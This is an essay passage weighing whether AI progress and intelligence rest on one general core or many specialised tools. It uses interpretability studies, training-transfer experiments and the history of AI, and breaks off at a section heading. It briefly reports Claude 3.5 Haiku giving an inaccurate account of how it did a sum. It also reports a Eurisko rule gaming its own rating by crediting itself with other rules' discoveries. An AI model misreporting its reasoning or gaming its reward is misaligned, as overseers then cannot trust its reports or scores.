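Arithmetic is a good place to look for a general method, since one exists and children learn it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models do short calculations such as "226 − 68 =" without written working. The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J.

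To find out which parts of a model mattered, the team ran it on one sum but replaced the output of a single component with what that component produces for a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer shifted, the component was important. In the smaller Llama model, the components they picked out in this way accounted for 96% of its performance. In the upper half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of them, were enough for any one operation. (A neuron here is a single unit that becomes active for certain inputs and then makes certain outputs more likely.)

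Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. No single neuron calculates 158, but many each raise its probability a little, and together they make it the most likely answer. The team called this a "bag of heuristics", and matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule.

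They then switched off all the neurons that followed one type of rule. Accuracy on sums where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. Switching off neurons chosen to match the particular sum lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. Saved copies of Pythia from earlier in training showed the rules building up gradually, with no sign of a different method before them.

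The models use many separate tools even for arithmetic, which has short general rules. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation weren't important for the other three. The models also made mistakes that a proper algorithm would not. On the problems they got wrong, many rules applied, but their combined effect was too weak to produce the right answer.

I would be wrong to stretch this to all arithmetic in all models, though.

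The researchers acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves after looking at the neurons, which biased them towards rules that people recognise. They also note that the Llama model receives any number up to 1,000 as a single token, not as separate digits. The column method that children learn therefore isn't really available to it. People also use tricks when they have to answer a problem like 226 − 68 in one second.

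### Adding on a clock face

Much smaller networks have learned a compact general rule. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112 as a clock starts again after 12, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it repeatedly on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

It memorised those within roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, while doing terribly on sums it hadn't seen. Then, after about 10,000 passes, it became almost perfect on the unseen ones as well. Researchers call this delayed understanding grokking. Nanda's team took the network apart and found that it treats each number as a position on a circle and adds by rotating. It scores every possible answer c to the sum a + b with, roughly,

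cos(2πk × (a + b − c) / 113)

added up over five values of k. For the right answer, the bracket is 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1 and the total is 5. With the five values that this network used, and equal weights, the neighbouring answer 38 would score about −2. Removing any of the five from the network's output badly damaged its answers, while removing everything else improved them slightly. The rule had also been growing inside the network for thousands of passes before the test scores showed any sign of it, so even this sudden improvement had a gradual cause.

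It is unclear how far this result generalises. The network was trained on a single task, with a penalty on large parameters that favours a compact solution over thousands of memorised answers. Any given sum appears rarely in a language model's training text, which covers many other subjects. Nikankin and colleagues doubt that findings from such small, specialised networks carry over to general-purpose models. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that even in small networks, slight changes to the set-up lead to a different algorithm, and that one network can run several algorithms side by side.

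A bag of heuristics and a single method are also less distinct than they look. A neuron that responds to even numbers represents a position on a circle with two places, one for even numbers and one for odd. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models use circular features when they add. Nikankin's team accepts this but regards these features as one part of the bag of heuristics. With enough circular features, and a few neurons for the approximate size of the answer, the bag starts to look like a single method.

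### Features that languages and tasks share

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced the model's internal steps using features, which are patterns of activity that each seem to stand for one idea. They found these features by training a second, more legible network to imitate parts of the first. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the approximate total while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, which did not match the steps the researchers had traced.

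Some of the last-digit features were also used outside arithmetic problems. One that handles adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was active when the model filled in the year of a journal citation, which it could work out by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. A memorised trick can therefore be used in several subjects, a kind of generality that neither view of intelligence describes very well.

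The team also found features shared between languages. They gave the model a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three cases, while other features represented the language of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and inserted those for synonyms, the model produced a synonym in each language. The proportion of all features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If the simplest form of the toolbox view were right, we might expect the model to have separate tools for French and Chinese.

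*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports the same arrangement in other models, where languages share a space in the middle layers and a small set of features near the end selects the language. Changing those late features suppressed one language and substituted another. This supports Anthropic's finding, but both studies used the same type of imitation network, so any distortion it introduces could appear in both. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The rest may be the prompts where the model's computation is messy.

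### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026, gives stronger evidence for a general mechanism. According to global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of them can read. If a language model has such a shared space, that would be one mechanism with uses in nearly every domain, whether or not the model could be conscious.

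The team looked for internal states that a model could put into words. They averaged over a thousand varied prompts to calculate, for each token in the vocabulary, which small change in a layer's activity would make the model more likely to produce that token later. This gave them a direction for each token, and they called the activity that a few of these directions can account for the J-space. It explains at most about a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

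The researchers could then swap one concept for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers. When they replaced it with "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden middle step, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

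The most relevant test for the dispute about general intelligence is whether many different processes use the same representation. The researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. They made the same change each time, and the model gave China's instead. They tested sixteen such relations across countries, months, animals and number words. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or in a form the method can't detect.

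A good deal of the model's work doesn't go through this space. When the model read a passage in Spanish, its J-space contained "Spanish". When the researchers changed that to "French" and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage with the same change, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

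The same division appeared when they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions barely declined. Performance on questions with a hidden middle step fell almost to zero in the strongest version of the test, and translation, analogies and summaries dropped well below the level of the intact Haiku 4.5. School mathematics held up much better when the model could write out its working, probably because it then had less to keep track of internally.

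In the garage, this would be a whiteboard. When one mechanic writes "alternator" on it, the others can use that to order parts, fix wiring or write the bill. Routine oil changes happen without it. The whiteboard is useful for almost every difficult job, as the core view requires, but it contains no knowledge of alternators and can't repair anything. John Duncan's multiple-demand network in the human brain seems to have a similar role.

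*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects responses from outside experts invited by Anthropic. Nanda, who now leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, found the case for a shared working memory persuasive. He and two students also tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The multilingual results held up, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which he thought might be due to his team's errors or to the weaker model. On questions with a hidden middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. This complicates the evidence for step-by-step reasoning, because "France" and "Paris" may have similar representations, so changing one could change the other without the model working through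 the steps. Anthropic had tested for this in its own model and found that the middle step took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than the answer.

Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study consciousness in AI raised a different problem in the same document. In the original theory, the workspace connects specialised modules, but Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown that such modules exist in the model. Butlin's group suggests that a language model may instead have many circuits that vary widely in sophistication and in how closely they work together. A shared stream of information could influence many of them without coordinating them.

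The neuroscientist Erik Hoel was much more hostile. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, he argues that the J-space is unfalsifiable as a way of tracking consciousness, starting from the fact that the researchers selected for whatever the model can put into words. His objection matters less for whether networks contain one mechanism or many. The method guarantees that the J-space is related to words, but not that a single swap will change a country's capital, language and continent together. It does mean that the researchers could have missed a general mechanism that the model can't put into words. They acknowledge that their method finds only concepts that fit in one token and captures the real workspace incompletely.

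### Does training in one subject help with others?

All of these studies examine networks after training. Another approach is to measure transfer directly by changing what a network is trained on and seeing which abilities improve.

Computer code is the usual test case because many developers believe it teaches models to reason. Jackson Petty and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training language models from scratch on different mixtures of code and ordinary text. In some mixtures code replaced part of the text, and in others it was added to a fixed amount of text. More code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks with a structured output, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula, but it could worsen performance on tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world.

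A team at the company Cohere, led by Viraat Aryabumi, found a more general benefit in the same year. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on world knowledge by up to 4.2%, in relative terms. Performance on code rose twelvefold, so the transfer to distant subjects was tiny compared with the direct gain.

Najoung Kim and colleagues studied a single skill, also in 2024. They gave models a few sentences describing the contents of several boxes and how things were moved around, then asked what was in one of the boxes. Models with a lot of extra training on code did better than the models they were built from, while extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit. This is easy to explain on the toolbox view, because programs are full of variables whose contents change, and tracking them is nearly the same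 task as tracking the boxes. If training on code had improved a general ability to reason, training on mathematics should have done so too.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for correct answers, has produced a more striking result. In 2025 Tian Xie and colleagues used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters on roughly 5,000 logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The model's score on problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose by 125%. The starting score was low, but the puzzles contain no mathematics of that kind, so the gain looks like the distant transfer that the core view predicts.

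Training can raise a model's score by bringing out skills it already has but seldom uses. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, whether or not its answers were right. Its score on a mathematics test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for accurate rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from bringing out habits the model had already picked up, such as a certain way of laying out its working. Random rewards didn't work on models from other families. Some of the benefit of the logic puzzles could have the same source, if they mainly encouraged the model to check its steps.

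In 2025, Chuxuan Hu and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing many models before and after this type of training and also training models on one subject at a time. The gains were large on tasks that resembled the training, but they transferred inconsistently to other tasks and could disappear when a subject required a different pattern of reasoning. This is closer to what the toolbox view predicts, although a pattern of reasoning is a fairly broad tool.

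Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, because training dozens of large models to compare them would be extremely expensive. The results may therefore understate transfer in larger models. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features between languages than a smaller model did. If larger models also share more features between subjects, training on logic puzzles could improve a large model's performance in mathematics or law more than a small model's.

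## Has AI progress come from a few large ideas or many small ones?

Experiments on transfer mostly use small models, but seventy years of AI research provide much more evidence about how machines improve. If the core view is right, a few ideas should have improved performance on many tasks at once. If the toolbox view is right, progress should have come from many modest improvements, and the systems with the most knowledge should be the best. Hanson and Yudkowsky both took positions before most of this evidence existed, so it is a fairly good test of their views.

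### Eurisko and Cyc

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing Eurisko, a program that worked by rules of thumb, such as looking at the extreme cases of anything that seemed interesting. Eurisko stored its rules in the same form as the subjects it worked on, so one rule could improve another. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a national tournament for a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Eurisko's fleet had many slow, heavily armoured ships, which looked absurd to experienced players, and it won. Eurisko won again the next year, after the organisers had changed the tournament rules.

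Lenat went over Eurisko's results every morning, and he credited himself with about 60% of the victory. Left alone, the program could go wrong. One of its rules became highly rated by adding its own name to the list of creators whenever another rule made a good discovery. Eurisko would also stall after a promising start, once it had used up the possibilities in its original rules.

Yudkowsky thought Lenat's program Eurisko stalled because it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search, while Lenat concluded that it knew too little. In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand until a machine knew enough to learn the rest by reading and asking questions. Hanson took Lenat's side in a December 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, the blog he then shared with Yudkowsky. He argued that anybody who thought Lenat had built the best self-improving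 program should take seriously Lenat's conclusion from it that "architecture is overrated". If AI is limited mainly by how much it knows, a new architecture is unlikely to let one system get far ahead of the others.

Cyc's staff entered each fact as a logical statement, such as one linking "Bob" to "engineer" through the relation "works as", and a separate program drew conclusions from chains of these statements. The company behind Cyc now claims about 25 million statements. Yudkowsky objected that the English names made the system look as though it understood more than it did. Without the names, "the cat is on the mat" becomes something like "the G1757 is in relation G1758 to the G1759", which could equally well describe a dog under a sofa. A reader replied that one such sentence could mean almost anything, but that a large enough collection, including facts about the shape of a cat's pupils,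 would fit only one interpretation. Language models give this reply some support, because they receive every token as an arbitrary number and learn what it means largely from the tokens that appear around it. Cyc had far fewer statements and couldn't learn more from ordinary text.

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also forecast that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible "well before" AIs able to use random human writing, because Cyc is more structured. A reader asked whether an AI might ignore curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia and scanned books. That is roughly what happened, and the leading language models don't depend on Cyc.

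So Hanson was wrong about hand-entered knowledge but may still have been right that content is the bottleneck. Language models are useful largely because they have absorbed trillions of words of human writing, which is content in his sense. Yudkowsky would emphasise that they absorbed it through a single general learning procedure. The design mattered because it made content easy to absorb.

One of Hanson's readers had used the board game Go to argue that this was the hard part. People had written hundreds of books that could turn a motivated beginner into a strong amateur, but nobody had written a program that played at that level, even though programmers could read the same books.

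### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. It used one neural network, trained on games between strong human players, to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. A search program used both networks to look ahead.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started with the rules and no human games. Unlike AlphaGo, it used no hand-designed descriptions of the board, and it had one network instead of two. For each move in its practice games, the network suggested candidates and the search program tried 1,600 continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choice and to predict the eventual winner. The improved network made the next searches better, and those searches were used to train it further. After three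 days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, the kind of content that was supposed to slow a newcomer down, and the program got better. As he understood Hanson's view, a strong system should need components from many companies, so a single laboratory shouldn't have been able to pull far ahead. Computer Go had also gone from never having come close to beating a professional to far beyond human ability in about two years, without the kind of self-improvement he had predicted. He admitted that he had lost money betting against such fast progress, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself.

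Hanson replied that computer science has always produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit straight lines to data far better than humans do, and he regarded AlphaGo Zero's method as another such tool. He expected any system as broad as the world economy to need complex combinations of these tools. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he added that experienced researchers can list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most real problems.

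In DeepMind's tests, merging the two networks raised AlphaGo's rating by about 600 points, and switching to a newer network design, the residual network, added about another 600. Both gains were large, since a player with a 600-point advantage should win roughly 97 games in 100. Researchers at Microsoft had developed residual networks for recognising photographs, so an idea from one domain greatly helped in a very different one, as the core view would predict.

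But AlphaGo Zero also needed a lot of hardware to learn. Each move in the practice games took about 0.4 seconds, so if a game lasts 200 moves, the system must have been playing about 1,500 games at once for three days. DeepMind's lead didn't last. Facebook released its own version in 2018, and it beat four leading Korean professionals without losing a game. Other laboratories could copy the design once DeepMind had described it, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

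Both men could reasonably keep their views after this. Go shows that the right architecture can replace human content in a domain where a machine can generate unlimited experience and the winner is always clear. Few jobs meet both conditions. DeepMind's next famous game-playing system, for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating human players.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton put AlphaGo Zero into a longer history. He argued that built-in human knowledge helps at first but eventually loses to methods that can use more computing power. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks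 that learned their own features replaced hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton identified search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

This is in one way the core view, because two methods would then account for most of the progress in very different fields. But Sutton also wrote that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. On that account, a simple learner acquires many tools.

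The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the most celebrated vision systems were convolutional networks, which people had designed to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. Learning to do this from scratch would have taken much more computing. He thought the networks needed more built-in knowledge. One had mistaken a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign, which no driver would do, because stop signs are red. He also argued that the networks still depend on human ingenuity, because people choose their design and collect their data. And he thought that any accounting of what these systems require should include the electricity they use.

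Later research weakened Brooks's main example. In 2020 a team at Google cut pictures into small squares and gave them to a network with almost no built-in knowledge of images. The network did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but at least as well as the best ones when trained on 300 million. Brooks's general point still holds at the smaller size, where built-in knowledge greatly reduced the data needed. The usefulness of a hand-made tool seems to depend on how much data and computing power is available to replace it.

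### How large were the big ideas?

The network that Google's team used for pictures was a transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017 for translating text. Most earlier language networks were LSTMs, which process one word at a time and compress the text so far into a running summary. A transformer keeps all the earlier words available and computes how much each one matters for the next prediction. It can also process the words of a training text in parallel, which suits modern chips. Transformers now handle text, speech, pictures and protein sequences, so the design is probably the best candidate for a single idea that improved nearly everything.

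*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) examines which ideas made language models more efficient to train. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the best by a factor approaching 2. Their gains overlapped, so the combination was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

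That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they trained both designs at a range of sizes. For each one, the avoidable part of the loss fell as a power of the computing used, C:

avoidable loss = constant × C^(−a)

The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so matching a transformer trained with an amount of computing C takes an LSTM computing in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage, the ratio of these two amounts, grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments the advantage was about 8-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives the figures below. Because the gains multiply, the shares are fractions of the logarithm of the total gain.

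| Change | Estimated gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360×** | **100%** |

The balance in the middle row corrects an earlier recipe. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended using extra computing mostly to train larger models. With a hundred times as much computing, their formula makes the model 29 times as large and the training text only 3.5 times as long. In 2022 DeepMind researchers working on a model named Chinchilla found that both should grow about tenfold. This finding was valuable, but it wasn't an insight into thinking.

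These shares seem to support the view that progress comes from a few large ideas. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. But their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated its trend to budgets several orders of magnitude larger than those in their experiments. Even in the more careful of their two calculations, the total could be anywhere from 485 to nearly 36,000 if the difference between the two exponents is a quarter smaller or larger than they measured. Still, the two largest changes accounted for most of the total in every version they tried.

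It is also unclear whether the transformer counts as one idea. It combines attention, the mechanism for picking out relevant words, with shortcut connections between layers and several other parts, and the main ingredients already existed. An LSTM differs from a transformer in all of these, so the 352 measures their combined effect. Someone with the toolbox view could fairly count five or six ideas.

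By these estimates, the gain from the transformer was about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017 and several hundred-fold at those of 2023, although the design had hardly changed. A large idea can therefore supply most of a decade's progress without causing a sudden jump, because its benefit grows only as fast as companies buy chips. The researchers estimate that at very small scales, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over roughly a decade, less than their 32-fold estimate for hardware.

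Computing was the largest contributor. The study that produced the figure of 22,000 also estimated that computing grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the decade. If we add Gundlach's three and a half orders of magnitude for algorithms, the transformer accounts for about a quarter of the total. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current boom, also succeeded mostly because of computing. Its error rate in an image recognition contest was almost 11 percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Its main ingredients were old, but its builders had worked out how to train a much bigger network on graphics chips.

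Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of better data, which may matter as much as the algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and a co-author compared the model designs of 2019 to 2025 with the training texts of the same years. In 2019 a leading open collection contained about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that enough Reddit users had liked. By 2025 developers could draw on the whole web and train a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and his co-author attribute most of the progress to data, but they call it naive to conclude that design hardly mattered. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, considers the similar possibility that most software progress comes from better data and the rest largely from scaling up a handful of ideas like the transformer. If that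 is right, Hanson's emphasis on content holds up much better than his choice of Cyc.

### Learning to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 13% for its previous model, GPT-4o. The score on graduate-level science questions rose from 56% to 78%, and results in programming contests also improved greatly.

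Scores rose on several very different tests at once, as we would expect if a core mechanism had improved. But a program can check the answers to all of these tests, and people who compared the early version of o1 with GPT-4o preferred o1 for mathematics and programming but not for writing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times more computing in the first stage of training. That would make the change a large idea, though much smaller than the transformer.

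Secrecy protected the advantage for only about four months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model with similar scores and described how it had trained the model. Hanson could count this as support for his view, since an AI laboratory had found one of the biggest lumps in the field's recent history and kept the details secret, but still faced close competition within months.

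Laboratories' later use of the method is closer to Minsky's picture. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for models, such as one for using a web browser and another for building financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job, as people do. His conclusion goes a bit too far, because a company might want models to have these skills now even if it expects them to learn on the job later.

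### From 45 minutes to 95 seconds

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows progress in more detail. Programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on a fixed set of eight graphics chips. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten records and the change behind each. The last column of the table gives each record's share of the total gain, again measured in logarithms.

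| Time (minutes) | Main change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 45.0 | Starting point | |
| 31.4 | Better learning rate and a new way of marking word order | 21% |
| 24.9 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting parameters | 13% |
| 22.3 | Improvements to Muon | 6% |
| 15.2 | Four changes to the network's design | 22% |
| 13.1 | Muon's extra work spread across the chips | 8% |
| 12.0 | Newer version of the programming framework | 5% |
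| 10.8 | Separate tables for reading and producing tokens | 6% |
| 8.2 | Shortcut connections and other changes | 16% |
| 7.8 | Less precise arithmetic | 3% |

No single record supplied as much as a quarter of the gain, and the largest combined four changes. If any one idea stands out, it is Muon, whose three records together account for about 28%. Muon was also useful outside the contest, where the Chinese company Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2, a model thousands of times larger.

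By early 2026 the record was under 97 seconds. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system of the same name then cut 1.6 seconds from it, mainly by improving how the program used the chips' memory and by avoiding repeated calculations. Two earlier AI systems had contributed gains of 0.9% and 1.3%. Overall, the contest has made training about 28 times as fast, almost entirely through steps that Hanson would call small.

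The contest is biased towards his view, however. Everyone started with a transformer, so the contest couldn't reward inventing one. And if the best ideas help little at small scale and a great deal at large scale, people trying to save seconds on eight chips will discard them. The speedrun and Gundlach's experiments are compatible, because people improve an existing design in small steps and occasionally somebody replaces it. Which of these counts as the normal way to make progress depends on whether we count the improvements or measure how much each one contributes.

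### Counting citations

Hanson's main evidence covers research as a whole. In a 2018 post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he cited a finding that if we divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, nearly every field has the same distribution, with many papers a little below average and a few far above it. He argued that if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. He said anyone could check this, and he expected no unusual concentration.

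Hanson also compared AlphaGo Zero to a large earthquake. One large earthquake shouldn't change our estimate of how often they happen, because we should already expect one now and then. Two lumps, or unusually large advances, in a row would be stronger evidence that such advances are common. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design and a great deal of computing beat more specialised programs. If GPT-3 counts as a lump, the second one may have arrived by 2020. Hanson could answer that GPT-3's main advantage was the human writing it was trained on, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human games.

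Citations measure attention, so they could hide differences between fields, as Hanson noted in an addition to his post. Suppose the best paper in one field makes machines 10% better and the best paper in another makes them a thousand times better. If researchers in each field cite its best paper most often, both papers could get the same share of their field's citations, and the citation curves would match even though progress in one field is far lumpier. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted to see evidence for it.

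Citation counts in machine learning can hide large differences in how much ideas matter to performance. The paper that introduced Adam, the standard rule for adjusting parameters before Muon, and the paper that introduced the transformer each have well over a hundred thousand citations. In Gundlach's experiments, the choice between Adam and an older rule made less than a factor of 2 difference at any scale, while the transformer made a difference of hundreds of times. Both papers deserve their high counts, since nearly everyone uses both ideas.

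On Overcoming Bias, one of Hanson's readers suggested that the curves match because academics write nearly all the papers that scientists count, whereas the most valuable advances may be company secrets. Hanson answered that the excitement about machine learning came from published results, so any lumps should appear in them. That was a good answer in 2018, but it is weaker now that leading companies publish few details of their best models. Another reader pointed out that the first atomic bomb depended on many small discoveries, none of which produced an explosion by itself. When the bomb worked, the yield went from zero to about 20 kilotons. Even smooth research can produce a jump if the result has a threshold, and counting papers would not reveal the jump in advance.

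### Whose predictions held up?

The LessWrong reviewer who gave Hanson a slight advantage on the debate's predictions found it harder to judge whether AI progress had come from a few insights or many. The reviewer leaned towards Hanson's answer, many, partly because OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3.

Readers disagreed about nearly every item. One replied that the main idea behind the transformer was very simple and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mostly in its computing budget. The reader expected someone to match GPT-4 within two or three years with a simple program containing at most two new insights. DeepSeek matched GPT-4 in December 2024, roughly when the reader had predicted, but its technical report describes more than two ideas, though far fewer than a hundred: a compressed form of attention, a network divided into specialist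 parts, an extra prediction task during training and low-precision arithmetic.

Another reader imagined sending either a warehouse of modern chips or the transformer paper back to 2008. The reader thought the paper would help more, because researchers who knew what to build could have bought or made the hardware. The reviewer answered that AlexNet had needed no new algorithm. Gundlach's results suggest that both were partly right. Even at a scale that a laboratory could have afforded in 2008, the transformer would have been perhaps ten or twenty times as efficient as an LSTM. The rest of its advantage, a further factor of roughly 18 to 35 by 2023, would have required the newer chips.

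The reviewer also searched the debate for a clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple architectures would generalise widely, and couldn't find one. Yudkowsky had predicted broad capability and said that only a few insights were missing, but a machine based on a few insights can still be complicated, as rockets are. Some readers thought deep learning had surprised both men about equally. This seems the fairest verdict, because neither expected a simple learning procedure to become broadly capable by training on much of what people had written.

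### An idea that nobody has had yet

Steven Byrnes would say that none of this history tests his view, because he thinks language models don't contain the undiscovered core. If he is right, the transformer, the bitter lesson and the speedrun are all facts about a different technology, whose progress could be smooth until somebody finds the core.

Others also suspect that something basic is missing. *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026) suggests that models have made little clear progress for several years in sample efficiency, meaning how much data a learner needs to become competent in a subject, and that developers have mostly widened and improved the data. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and a co-founder of OpenAI, regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects an age of research to follow.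 But a missing ingredient need not be small or simple, and fifty modest improvements could close the gap in sample efficiency.

Byrnes's claim is hard to refute because however long people search without finding the core, he can say they haven't looked in the right place. But he cites the human brain as proof that such a core can exist, so it would weaken his case much more if neuroscientists found that different parts of the cortex learn by different rules, each with its own complicated machinery. It would also weaken his case if, after a long series of small changes, the descendants of today's language models could master unfamiliar subjects as quickly as people do. He could then retreat to saying that a more efficient core exists somewhere, but that claim would matter much less.

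The transformer is mild evidence against Byrnes's expectation of a sudden arrival from a cheap project. It is the largest single idea in the record, and its advantage was modest at small scale and grew with spending. Byrnes needs an idea that is already far ahead on a small budget. The BabyLM challenge offers one test of this. Since 2023, researchers have competed in it to train language models on 100 million words or fewer, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. Entrants have made real progress on tests of grammar, mostly by adjusting existing designs, but none has come close to the general competence of a thirteen-year-old. The test is harsh, because a child also sees, touches and plays, while these models learn only from text. Still, if someone did find the core, a contest like this is one of the first places it should show, and each year of small gains makes it a little less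 likely that the core is simple and easy to find.

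## What do the uneven abilities of leading AI models show?

Better training has improved language models at nearly everything, but by very different amounts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the model in September 2026, Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best figure of 240. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reported that the same model got only 101 of 161 tasks right on all three attempts in a test of reading scientific images.

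Someone with the toolbox view can easily explain this unevenness by saying that Astra has acquired good tools for number theory and worse ones for pictures. They would argue that if one mechanism produced most of Astra's abilities, those abilities should be more even.

Researchers call such uneven abilities jagged, a word that became popular after a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants. The consultants who used it did better and faster work on 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe. On another task, chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants working alone. The researchers used the phrase "jagged technological frontier" to describe how AI can do some tasks well but not others that seem similarly difficult.

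O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that in July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the term "jagged intelligence" for models that solve complex maths problems but fail at very easy ones. One had just answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Three minutes later Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy wondered whether he had seen it before. Karpathy's phrase makes a stronger claim than "jagged frontier", which describes the jobs a tool is good for, because it suggests something odd about the mind doing them.

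### A profile of one model

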